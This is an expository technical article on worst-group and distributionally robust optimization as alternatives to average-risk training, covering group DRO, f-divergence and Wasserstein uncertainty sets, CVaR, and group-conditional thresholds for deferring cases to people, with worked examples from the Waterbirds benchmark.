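# Worst-group and distributionally robust optimization as alternatives to average risk

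## Average error, worst-group error and the decision to defer

Distributionally robust optimization is a family of methods for making a decision, or training a model, that holds up under the worst of a chosen set of conditions. In worst-group optimization, which belongs to this family, the conditions are named groups of cases. In machine learning, both are alternatives to the standard practice of minimizing a model's average error. An average doesn't show where the errors fall. A medical classifier with 97% accuracy might spread its errors thinly over all patients, or it might misclassify nearly every patient of one rare kind.

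The same difficulty arises when a system can decline to answer. Where errors have serious consequences, its operators can let it answer only when its confidence is high and pass the remaining cases to a person. Someone must then decide how much confidence is enough, often by keeping the average error among the answered cases below a limit.

### Average risk and the Waterbirds task

A loss is a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training usually runs on a smoother substitute, such as cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label, because the 0-or-1 count moves in jumps and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. A model's expected risk is its average loss over the whole distribution of cases. Nobody can observe that whole distribution, so standard training, known as empirical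 risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average over the training examples instead:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, ℓ the loss, and x and y an input and its correct label. Every example has the same weight, so a group that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the total weight.

An image task called Waterbirds illustrates the consequence. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs from a catalogue of bird species and pasting them onto scenes from a second collection. The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The model has to label each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, puffin or mallard) or a landbird (any other species).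 In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

In Waterbirds, label and background together give four groups. On most benchmarks of this kind, a group is one combination of a label and an attribute, and an example's group label records which group it belongs to. The Waterbirds groups are very unequal in size. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts 3,498 of the 4,795 training images in the largest group, landbirds on land, and 56 (1.2%) in the smallest, waterbirds on land.

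The link between background and label is a spurious correlation that holds in most of the training data but not in every group. A classifier that uses only the background labels about 95% of the training images correctly but gets every waterbird on land wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy within any single group, is therefore 0%. Real networks are less extreme. The ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained with standard settings reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy.

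Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation and test sets, instead of keeping the 95% skew, so that they had enough images of the rare groups to measure accuracy. They then reweighted the average test accuracy to match the training proportions. They warned that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set, which is what most practitioners would have. At the training proportions, about 14 of the 1,199 validation images would be waterbirds on land, so one image would change that group's measured accuracy by about seven percentage points.

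The pattern in the toy problem of birds on the wrong background also occurs in medicine. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia detector that relied on markers specific to each hospital's X-rays, which correlated with how common pneumonia was there. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients matter most because some of them are not yet diagnosed.

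### Minimising the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average over one distribution with the worst average over many:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

The inner maximization finds the distribution Q on which a given model's expected loss is largest. The outer minimization then chooses the model for which that largest loss is smallest. The set of distributions allowed for Q is the uncertainty set, which the operations-research literature also calls the ambiguity set.

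How DRO behaves depends mostly on which distributions are in that set. If the set contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as ERM. If it contains every conceivable distribution, the objective becomes the loss on the worst case, and a model trained that way may be useless for anything else. Practical versions use sets between these extremes, and two of them matter most here.

Group DRO minimizes the worst expected loss over all mixtures of the known groups. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the highest group loss. The worst mixture therefore consists entirely of the worst group, and the objective equals that group's loss. On Waterbirds, whenever the 56 waterbirds on land have the highest average loss, they alone determine the objective, however well the model does on the 3,498 landbirds on land. To minimize this objective,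 the training procedure moves weight onto groups with high loss.

Robustness to nearby distributions considers every distribution within a stated distance of the training distribution. The most common distances in this literature are the φ-divergences, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence. With these, moving to a nearby distribution amounts to reweighting individual examples, so groups don't have to be specified. But the worst case puts weight on whichever examples have high loss, and these may be mislabelled or just unusual photographs rather than members of a neglected group.

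Group DRO thus allows very large shifts, but only in the proportions of a few groups, whereas a ball of nearby distributions allows limited shifts in every direction. Group DRO offers no protection if the photographs of landbirds on land all become blurrier, because that is a change within a group. A small ball may not include a population entirely of waterbirds on land, and a ball large enough to include it also contains many implausible distributions.

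### From operations research to neural networks

Distributionally robust optimization is older than its use in machine learning. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed robust optimization, which uses no probabilities and guards against the worst value a parameter can take within a set. Robust optimization saw little development until the late 1990s, when several groups of researchers revived it.

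Early work on DRO mostly followed Scarf and described the uncertainty set by means, variances and similar quantities. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so these sets include distributions that historical data would rule out. In *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (2011; published in *Management Science* in 2013), Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues used the data directly. They took the observed frequencies of a set of scenarios and included every probability vector within a certain φ-divergence of them, choosing the radius to make the region an approximate statistical confidence set at a level such as 95%. They showed that a computer can still solve the resulting problem efficiently for most of the usual divergences, and applied the method to investment and inventory problems.

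In that setting, optimizing for the worst case protects against a poor estimate of the true probabilities, which are fixed but estimated from a finite sample. The uncertainty set shrinks as data accumulate. Machine learning researchers used the same formula to guard against a real change between the training data and the cases a model is later applied to. More data from the old distribution do not reduce that uncertainty.

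Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found that distributionally robust optimization over a φ-divergence ball did not suit classification well. They proved that it tends to return a classifier suited to the original training distribution, which ERM already aims for. They attributed this to the freedom to reweight every example separately, and proposed having the user sort the training data into categories and letting only the proportions of the categories change. Sagawa and colleagues applied the group version to large neural networks, with groups drawn from known spurious correlations, and found that it needed unusually strong regularisation (restraints that stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly) to help much.

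This line of work gained realism but required more information, because somebody has to know which groups matter and annotate the training examples accordingly. Delzer and Bender compared correction methods on scarce and heavily skewed image data and found that the need for group labels made many of the methods harder to use in practice.

### Answering, abstaining and deferring

A selective classifier is a model that answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. The idea dates back to the 1950s, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied it to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. The simplest measure of a deep network's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any label. Coverage is the share of cases on which the classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage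 and usually lowers the overall selective risk too, since confident predictions tend to be right more often.

When the unanswered cases go to a person, the cut-off is a deference threshold. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, describes the arrangement for language models that state a confidence alongside each answer. The operator fixes the highest tolerable error rate. A calibration set, meaning held-out cases with known correct answers, then serves to find the threshold that leaves the most cases to the machine while keeping its error rate within that limit. Because a calibration set is only a sample, a careful procedure adds a margin for bad luck and delivers a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee, with probability 99.9%, an error rate of 2% on the ImageNet photograph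 collection while answering almost 60% of the test images. (An error there meant that the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses.)

A guarantee of this sort covers all answered cases pooled together, and the name for it is a marginal guarantee. A group-conditional guarantee holds within each named group. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) has a compact notation for the difference. Let S be the confidence, t the threshold and G the group. Then

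$$R(t) = P(\text{error} \mid S \ge t), \qquad R_g(t) = P(\text{error} \mid S \ge t,\; G = g)$$

A marginal guarantee at level α keeps R(t) at or below α, while a group-conditional guarantee keeps R_g(t) at or below α for every group g. Since R(t) is the average of the group error rates, weighted by each group's share of the answered cases, the group-conditional guarantee implies the marginal one, but not the reverse.

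### What a marginal limit permits

Suppose a system answers 10,000 cases under a marginal error limit of 2%, and 100 of those cases belong to a rare group. The limit allows 200 errors, so the system can get all 100 rare cases wrong, plus another 100 of the remaining 9,900, and still meet it. Its error rate is then 100% on the rare group and about 1% on the other cases.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give a clinical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor's forecasts of how patients will respond to a drug can be right 95% of the time overall but never right for patients under 25, provided they are right often enough for older patients. They observe that accurate forecasts for other people would not reassure a young patient.

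One could try to protect the rare group by tightening the pooled limit. Barber and colleagues calculate the required limit by multiplying the error rate wanted within the group by the group's share of cases. For a 2% limit inside a group that makes up 1% of the answered cases, the pooled limit has to be 0.02%. That is a hundred times stricter than the original limit, and few systems could meet it without deferring most of their cases.

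The marginal limit also depends on the mix of cases staying the same. If the rare group grows from 100 to 500 of the 10,000 answered cases and the error rates within groups do not change, the total rises to about 596 errors, roughly three times what the limit allows. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in language models answering multiple-choice questions. After a mild change in the mix of groups, a standard pooled threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials.

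### Training for the worst case and deferring by it

Worst-case training and worst-case thresholds are separate choices. A team can train a model with group DRO and set its threshold by pooled error, or train with ordinary ERM and set the threshold strictly enough that even the worst group's error stays within the limit.

Whether worst-case training works is an empirical question. The answer depends on whether it gives a lower worst-group error than well-tuned ERM, how much it reduces average accuracy, and how much of the improvement remains when group labels are missing or wrong.

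Whether a worst-case target should set a deference threshold depends partly on workload and values. A system can meet even the strictest error limit by deferring every case, since at zero coverage it makes no errors of its own. A strict threshold sends more work to people, and someone has to judge whether protecting a small group justifies that work.

The methods also differ in when they need group labels. Group DRO uses them during training, and the finished model needs only the photograph or the text. Setting a separate threshold for each group requires knowing the group of every new case. A single threshold strict enough for all groups requires group labels only in the calibration set, but it sends more cases from the easy groups to a person.

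The effect of raising the confidence threshold depends on how the model was trained. Jones and colleagues found that a higher threshold sometimes lowered worst-group accuracy in ERM models, because those models were confidently wrong in that group. In group DRO models, higher thresholds improved accuracy in every group. A strict threshold is therefore a poor substitute for a model whose confidence reflects its accuracy in the worst group.

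## The mathematics of training for the worst group

### The objective

Group DRO treats the training data as a collection of m groups and looks for the parameters θ that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g \in \{1,\dots,m\}} L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here P_g is the distribution of cases within group g, so L_g is that group's expected loss. Algorithms usually work with a second form, in which the maximum runs over all mixtures of the groups:

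$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_{g} q_g = 1$$

The two forms agree because a weighted average of group losses is never higher than the highest of them. The sum is linear in q, so it always has a maximum at a corner of the set of weights, where a single group holds all the weight. If two groups tie for the highest loss, any mixture of the two gives that same loss.

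The mixture form is still useful because training needs a mixture to reach the solution. Take a model with one parameter and two groups, with losses L_A = θ² and L_B = 4(θ − 1)². Training on A alone would move θ to 0, where B's loss is 4, and training on B alone would move it to 1, where A's loss is 1. The higher of the two losses is smallest at θ = 2/3, where both equal 4/9. The weighted gradients of the two losses cancel at that point only if A has weight 2/3 and B has weight 1/3.

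### The algorithm as a game

Sagawa and colleagues find these weights by setting up a game between two players. One player adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss, and the other adjusts the group weights to raise it. The weights start out equal, and each step has four parts:

1. Draw a group g uniformly at random, then draw an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss on the example and η_q is a step size.
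3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Move the parameters a small step down the gradient of the loss on that example, scaled by q_g.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the step size is 0.1, and both losses enter at every step. The first update multiplies the weights by e^0.02 ≈ 1.020 and e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. After rescaling, they are 0.48 and 0.52. If the losses stayed constant for ten steps, the ratio of the weights would grow to e^0.8 ≈ 2.23, and the worse group would have a weight of 0.69. The version that draws one example at a time would need about twenty steps to reach that weight, since each group is drawn only half the time.

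In real training the losses do change. As the worse group gains weight, the model improves on it and the gap narrows. Once the losses are equal, the weights stop moving but don't return to their starting values, so the algorithm can settle on weights such as 2/3 and 1/3.

An earlier group DRO algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, and they attribute the stability of their own version to its gradual update. Their version's run time was within 5% of that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, because both methods spend most of their time computing the loss and its gradient.

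Many implementations draw a batch from the whole training set instead of choosing a group first. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) describes one that multiplies each example's gradient by its group's weight and divides it by the group's share of the data. On Waterbirds with equal group weights, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would count about 21 times as much as in ERM, and each landbird on land about a third as much. The updates are noisy because the rare group's contribution comes from very few images per batch. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues reduce this noise by drawing more examples from the heavily weighted groups.

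### How fast the algorithm converges

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss. Let ε_T be the gap between the worst-group loss after T steps and the lowest achievable one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \;\le\; 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(R^2G^2 + M^2\log m)}{T}}$$

where R limits the size of the parameter vector, G limits how steeply the loss can change with the parameters, and M is the largest possible loss. The gap shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

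The proof uses each player's regret, which is how much worse the player did over the whole game than with the best single choice in hindsight. The gap is at most the sum of the two regrets divided by T. Each regret grows in proportion to √T, which gives the 1/√T rate.

The result requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, which rules out neural networks with hidden layers. The guarantee applies to the average of all the parameter vectors visited during training, whereas practitioners normally keep the last one or the one that does best on validation data. Every example must also be an independent draw from its group. With four groups and R, G and M all equal to 1, the bound guarantees an expected gap of 0.1 only after about 153,000 steps, of which about 38,000 would draw from the smallest group. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images. Sampling them repeatedly gives independent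 draws only from the training set, so the bound then applies to worst-group *training* loss.

Later work mainly improved the dependence on the number of groups. The factor m in front of the square root comes from drawing groups uniformly, which makes the gradient estimates very noisy. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, draw each group with probability equal to its current weight. They borrowed the weight update from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler learns which slot machine pays best while seeing only the result of the machine just played. Their better algorithm has a gap of order √(m/T) with the other constants fixed, so it needs on the order of m/ε² samples to reach a gap of ε, compared with m²(log m)/ε² under the bound of Sagawa and colleagues.

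Soma and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order for every convex problem. With T draws spread over m groups, some group gets only about T/m of them, and it takes on the order of 1/ε² draws to detect that one group's loss is ε higher than the others'. In tests with linear models, their algorithms converged faster than the original algorithm on US census records divided into six groups by race and sex, and their advantage grew as the number of groups in synthetic data rose from 10 to 100.

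Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, found a gap in that analysis. The weight player's losses depend on its own earlier choices, through their effect on the model, and the proof didn't handle this dependence properly. Using a different bandit method, they proved that on the order of m(log m)/ε² samples suffice, both on average and with high probability. This is within a logarithmic factor of the lower limit.

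For groups of unequal size, one of their methods learns from each group at close to the best rate possible for that group alone, as long as the group is no larger than the square of the smallest group's size. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, and 56 squared is 3,136, so in a convex problem with the same group sizes, only the largest group (3,498 images) would be too large.

Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, get below the lower limit by assuming that, whatever the parameters, at most β groups have clearly higher losses than the rest. The main term in the sample requirement then grows with β instead of m. If three of 20 groups always stand out, for example, most of the sampling can go to those three. The algorithm first has to find them, and in the basic version the number of samples needed to do so grows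 with the number of parameters, which would be prohibitive for a large network. A second version removes that dependence when the target precision is much finer than the gap between the high-loss groups and the rest. The assumption has to hold for every parameter setting, but their experiments checked it only around the best one.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks* (2026) extends the algorithm to data that stay on separate machines. For each worker in the network, the gap shrinks as √((log m)/T).

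### When fixed weights would do

Instead of playing the game, one might minimize an ordinary average loss using the weights the game would end with, an older method called importance weighting. Sagawa and colleagues show that such weights exist when the loss is continuous and convex, and the sets of allowed parameters and distributions are convex, closed and bounded. Under these conditions, the group DRO solution also minimizes the ordinary expected loss under some worst-case distribution Q*. The proof uses a minimax theorem, under which the order in which the players move does not matter.

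In the one-parameter example, Q* gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Equal weights, the usual heuristic for correcting unequal group sizes, would put θ at 0.8 and give group A a loss of 0.64, compared with 0.44 at the group DRO solution. The right weights depend on how each group's loss changes with the parameters, so finding them is as hard as solving the original problem.

Even with the right weights, minimizing the weighted average of the group losses may not single out the model with the lowest worst-group loss. If one group's loss is θ and the other's is 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1, the equally weighted average is 0.5 for every θ, but only θ = 0.5 minimizes the worst-group loss.

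Without convexity, there may be no weights for which minimizing the weighted loss also minimizes the worst-case loss. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter. A compromise value of the parameter has the lowest worst-case loss, 0.6. Two other values, θ₁ and θ₂, each suit one of the points but have a loss of 1.0 on the other. For any choice of weights, the weighted loss is lowest at θ₁ or θ₂, not at the compromise.

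For example, suppose that one parameter gives a loss of 0 on the first point and 1.0 on the second, another gives the reverse, and a compromise gives 0.6 on both. The weighted average loss at the compromise is 0.6 for any weights. The parameter that suits the more heavily weighted point has a weighted average loss of at most 0.5, because the other point has at most half the weight. Minimizing the average therefore always leaves one point with a high loss, whereas minimizing the worst-case loss selects the compromise.

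### When the model fits every training example

A large neural network can usually drive its loss on every training example almost to zero. Losses are never negative, so a model with zero average loss has zero loss on every group and is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. A model with nearly zero average loss is nearly optimal for both, because a group's loss can't exceed the average loss divided by the group's share of the data. On Waterbirds, for example, an average training loss of 0.0001 means a loss of at most 0.0086 on the 56 waterbirds on land. Group DRO then has almost no training loss left to reduce, even if the model misclassifies many *new* waterbirds on land.

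A large network has many settings that fit the training data perfectly, and some of them will do better than others on new cases from the rare group. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some kinds of model, minimizing a weighted average of the training losses doesn't lead to a better setting than minimizing the ordinary average, even if the weights change during training, as they do in group DRO.

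The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Weighting the examples changes how much of each input is added, but the step is still a combination of the same inputs. If no input is a linear combination of the others, training can reach exactly one perfect fit from a given starting point. Suppose a model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with a target value of 1. Training ends at (1, 1, 0) because neither example can change the third parameter. Giving the second example ten times the weight makes the second parameter reach 1 sooner but doesn't change the final solution.

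Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They extended the result to very wide neural networks trained with squared loss, which behave almost like linear models. As the width grows, the difference between the reweighted network's predictions and the ERM network's shrinks to zero.

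Classification usually uses the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy), which never reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing. In a linear model their direction still converges, giving the classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. That boundary doesn't depend on the weights either.

Regularization can break the equivalence, but only if it's strong. For squared loss and very wide networks, Zhai and colleagues show that if a regularized model still gets its training error below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most O(√ε). A penalty therefore has to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before the group weights can matter. Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that group DRO needed unusually strong regularization to help much. Zhai and colleagues also note that replacing the exponential tail of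 the logistic loss with one that falls off more slowly makes the final linear classifier depend on the group weights.

The theorem applies to linear or extremely wide models trained for a very long time. Networks of ordinary width can learn new features during training, which the theory rules out, and practitioners often stop training early. The result is therefore good evidence that reweighting does little when a model fits all its training data, and weaker evidence about networks whose training stops before that point. The theorem also does not apply when a model cannot fit all the data. The linear models that Soma and colleagues trained on census data had 101 input features for 48,842 people, far too few to fit every record. The weights can still change the result in such cases, as in the one-parameter example, where equal weights put θ at 0.8 instead of 2/3.

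### Unavoidable error

Group DRO compares groups by their raw loss, and some groups are harder than others for reasons that no model can fix. The photographs may be blurred, or the outcome may be partly random. Suppose that the lowest achievable error is 30% in group A and 2% in group B, and that two models are available:

| | Error in A | Error in B | Worst error | Excess in A | Excess in B | Worst excess |
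|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30% | 25% | 30% | 0 points | 23 points | 23 points |
| Model 2 | 31% | 3% | 31% | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |

Worst-group risk selects model 1, which saves one point in a group that is hard for everyone and gives up 22 points in the other. Worst-group excess risk first subtracts the lowest achievable error in each group, and selects model 2:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \Big[ L_g(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta') \Big]$$

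Agarwal and Zhang study this objective for general sets of distributions in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022). They call the quantity in brackets regret, meaning a model's loss compared with that of the best model for the group, not a player's regret in a game. In their example, a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, must predict two quantities under squared error. One quantity is always 0.1, and the other is a fair coin flip coded as 0 or 1. DRO chooses 0.6 because it does slightly better on the coin, where the loss is high whatever one predicts. The worst excess loss is 0.21 for a prediction of 0.6, compared with 0.03 for a prediction of 0.3.

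The excess-risk rule, which minimizes the largest gap between a group's error and its lowest achievable error, can do worse than DRO. Suppose the lowest achievable errors are 0% in group A and 40% in group B. One model has errors of 50% in A and 90% in B, and a second has errors of 51% in A and 40% in B. The worst excess is 50 points for the first model and 51 for the second, so the rule selects the first, despite its 90% error in B. Most people would choose the second, as DRO does. Which objective is better depends on whether a group's high loss reflects irreducible noise or a model that serves the group badly.

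Computing excess risk also requires estimating the lowest achievable loss in each group, which is hard for a group with few examples. If an overparameterized network can fit any group perfectly, the estimated minimum training loss is zero in every group, so subtracting it changes nothing and the objective reduces to group DRO. A useful estimate would have to come from held-out data. For simpler models, *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) develops algorithms for the objective.

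A different remedy is to stop one group with persistently high loss from determining the whole objective. Zhang and colleagues minimize the average loss of the k worst groups instead of the single worst. Soma and colleagues reach the same objective by capping the weight on any group. If every example is its own group, this becomes conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a given fraction of examples with the highest losses. The cap reduces the influence of an outlier group, but it also weakens the protection for a small group that the model actually neglects.

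### What the theory says about deep networks

The convergence results show that the game solves the stated problem when losses are convex, and how much data that takes. They do not cover deep networks, whose losses are nonconvex, though Sagawa and colleagues report empirically that the algorithm behaves well on them. Recent work has relaxed the convexity assumption in particular cases. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) gives an algorithm for a single neuron. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) treats group DRO as one application of a more general method, which requires a condition on the shape of the objective that is hard to check for a real network. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply the weight update to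 training language models, but their theoretical guarantee again assumes an idealized convex problem.

Even a perfect optimizer would minimize only the training loss. Performance on new cases depends on how well each group's training examples represent the group, and the smallest group is the limiting factor. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives a bound on the true worst-group loss when group DRO's settings are chosen on validation data. The bound depends on the size of the smallest group in both the training set and the validation set, so adding examples to the large groups doesn't tighten it.

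Agarwal and Zhang's guarantee for excess risk has the same limitation. In its simplified form, the error term is of order B/√n, where n is the number of training examples and B is the largest factor by which the target distribution can overweight an example. For a population made up entirely of waterbirds on land, B is about 86 and n is 4,795, so B/√n is roughly 1.2. A bound of that size is uninformative when losses can't exceed 1.

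The limit is partly due to sample size. With 56 held-out images from a group, the standard error of the measured accuracy can be as large as 6.7 percentage points, regardless of how the model was trained. Guaranteeing a standard error of at most one point would take 2,500 images from that group.

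## The mathematics of training for the worst nearby distribution

Group DRO protects only the groups that somebody has named and labelled, and often nobody has done so. An online speech recogniser, for instance, rarely has data on its users' accents. Training for the worst nearby distribution needs no groups, only a way to measure distance from the training distribution P. The usual measures are f-divergences and the Wasserstein distance, which allow different kinds of shift.

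### Reweighting examples and moving them

An f-divergence (φ-divergence in operations research) compares two distributions through the ratio r of the probabilities they give to the same case:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[f(r)\big], \qquad r = \frac{dQ}{dP}$$

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. The uncertainty set is the ball of every Q whose divergence from P is at most a radius ρ. The expected loss under Q equals the average under P of r times the loss, so finding the worst Q means finding the worst weights for the training examples. The weights must average 1, and ρ limits how unequal they can be.

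Ten training examples, eight with a loss of 0.1 and two with a loss of 1.0, have a mean loss of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.36. With the chi-squared divergence, the worst-case loss at radius ρ is the mean plus √ρ times the standard deviation, until some weight reaches zero. At radius 0 this is the ERM loss, 0.28. At radius 1 the two high-loss examples each have weight 3 and the others 0.5, which gives 0.64. At radius 4 the weights are 5 and 0, and the worst-case loss is 1.0. A larger radius changes nothing, because all the weight is already on the highest losses.

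If the ball is defined by Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared divergence, no distribution in it can include a case that has zero probability under P, however large the radius. In practice P is the training sample, so the ball contains only reweighted versions of that sample. If every training photograph is sharp, no distribution in the ball includes a blurred one.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another:

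$$W_p(Q,P) = \Big(\min_{\pi} \int d(x,x')^p \, d\pi(x,x')\Big)^{1/p}$$

The minimum runs over all plans π for moving P's probability to where Q has it, and d is the distance between two cases. Suppose half the data have the value 1 and half have the value 3. With p = 1 and a radius of 0.5, every value can move by 0.5, or a quarter of the data can move from 1 to 3. A Wasserstein ball can therefore contain distributions with new cases, such as slightly blurrier photographs, and it also allows some change in the proportions of existing cases if they are close enough together.

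At radius 0, the ball contains only the distribution of the training sample. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that once the radius reaches the largest distance between any two possible cases, the problem becomes classical robust optimization, which guards against the single worst case. In a numerical test, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) finds the worst-case distribution from the Wasserstein ball more realistic than the one from the other kind of ball.

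How well training for the worst nearby distribution works depends on whether the distance used to define "nearby" reflects the shifts that actually occur. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) gives an example in which the Wasserstein ball is centred on a poor estimate from 40 observations. The true distribution lies at a squared distance of 0.03396 from the centre, while a misleading distribution that leaves out part of the range lies at 0.03329. Any ball around this centre that is large enough to include the true distribution therefore also includes the misleading one.

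### Conditional value at risk and its bound on every group

The previous section reached conditional value at risk (CVaR) by capping the weight on any one example. At level α, no example may have more than 1/α times its ordinary weight:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{r}\Big\{ \mathbb{E}_P[r\,\ell] \;:\; 0 \le r \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\;\; \mathbb{E}_P[r] = 1 \Big\}$$

The maximum puts as much weight as the cap allows on the highest losses, so CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the data. For the ten losses, CVaR at 20% is the average of the worst two, which is 1.0. At 40% it is the average of the worst four, (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.55.

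For training, a second form is more convenient. Pick any number η. Since the weights average 1, subtracting η from every loss and adding it back leaves the weighted average unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[r\,\ell] \;=\; \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[r(\ell-\eta)] \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The inequality holds because r is never negative and never above 1/α. It becomes an equality when η sits at the boundary of the worst fraction α and every example above η has the maximum weight. Hence

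$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big] \Big\}$$

At 40%, setting η to 0.1 gives 0.1 + 2.5 × 0.18 = 0.55, as before. This dual form requires finding only one number, η, instead of a weight for every example, and gradient descent can adjust η along with the model. Examples with losses below η have no effect on the model's update.

CVaR also bounds the loss of groups that nobody has identified. Suppose a group makes up a share s ≥ α of the data. Its mean loss is the weighted average that gives weight 1/s to its members and 0 to the rest of the data. Since 1/s is at most 1/α, those weights satisfy the cap, so the group's mean loss can't exceed CVaR at level α. This bound holds for every such group, including overlapping ones. In the example, any group of four or more has a mean loss of at most 0.55.

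The bound can be loose. If the ten examples form two groups of five with one bad example in each, both groups have a mean loss of 0.28, but CVaR at 50% is 0.46. Minimising CVaR then reduces the loss on the worst half of the data, which includes examples from both groups.

A chi-squared ball gives a similar but weaker guarantee. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the chi-squared worst case is never below CVaR when the ball has the radius usually chosen for this guarantee, (1/α − 1)². For the ten losses, with α = 40%, this worst case is 0.82. That radius is larger than necessary for groups smaller than half the data, because weights capped at 1/α have a chi-squared divergence of at most 1/α − 1. A ball of radius 1/α − 1 gives 0.72.

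### Groups that shrink when the model fails them

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, made the early case for training without group labels. They considered a service that retrains on data from its own users. People it serves badly tend to leave, which shrinks their share of the next training set. The number of users λ in group k changes from round to round as

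$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where R_k is the group's current loss, ν the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and b_k the number of newcomers. Suppose that users leave in proportion to the error rate and 1,000 people join each group in every round. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, and one with a 50% error rate at 2,000. Groups that join in equal numbers thus end up supplying five-sixths and one-sixth of the data.

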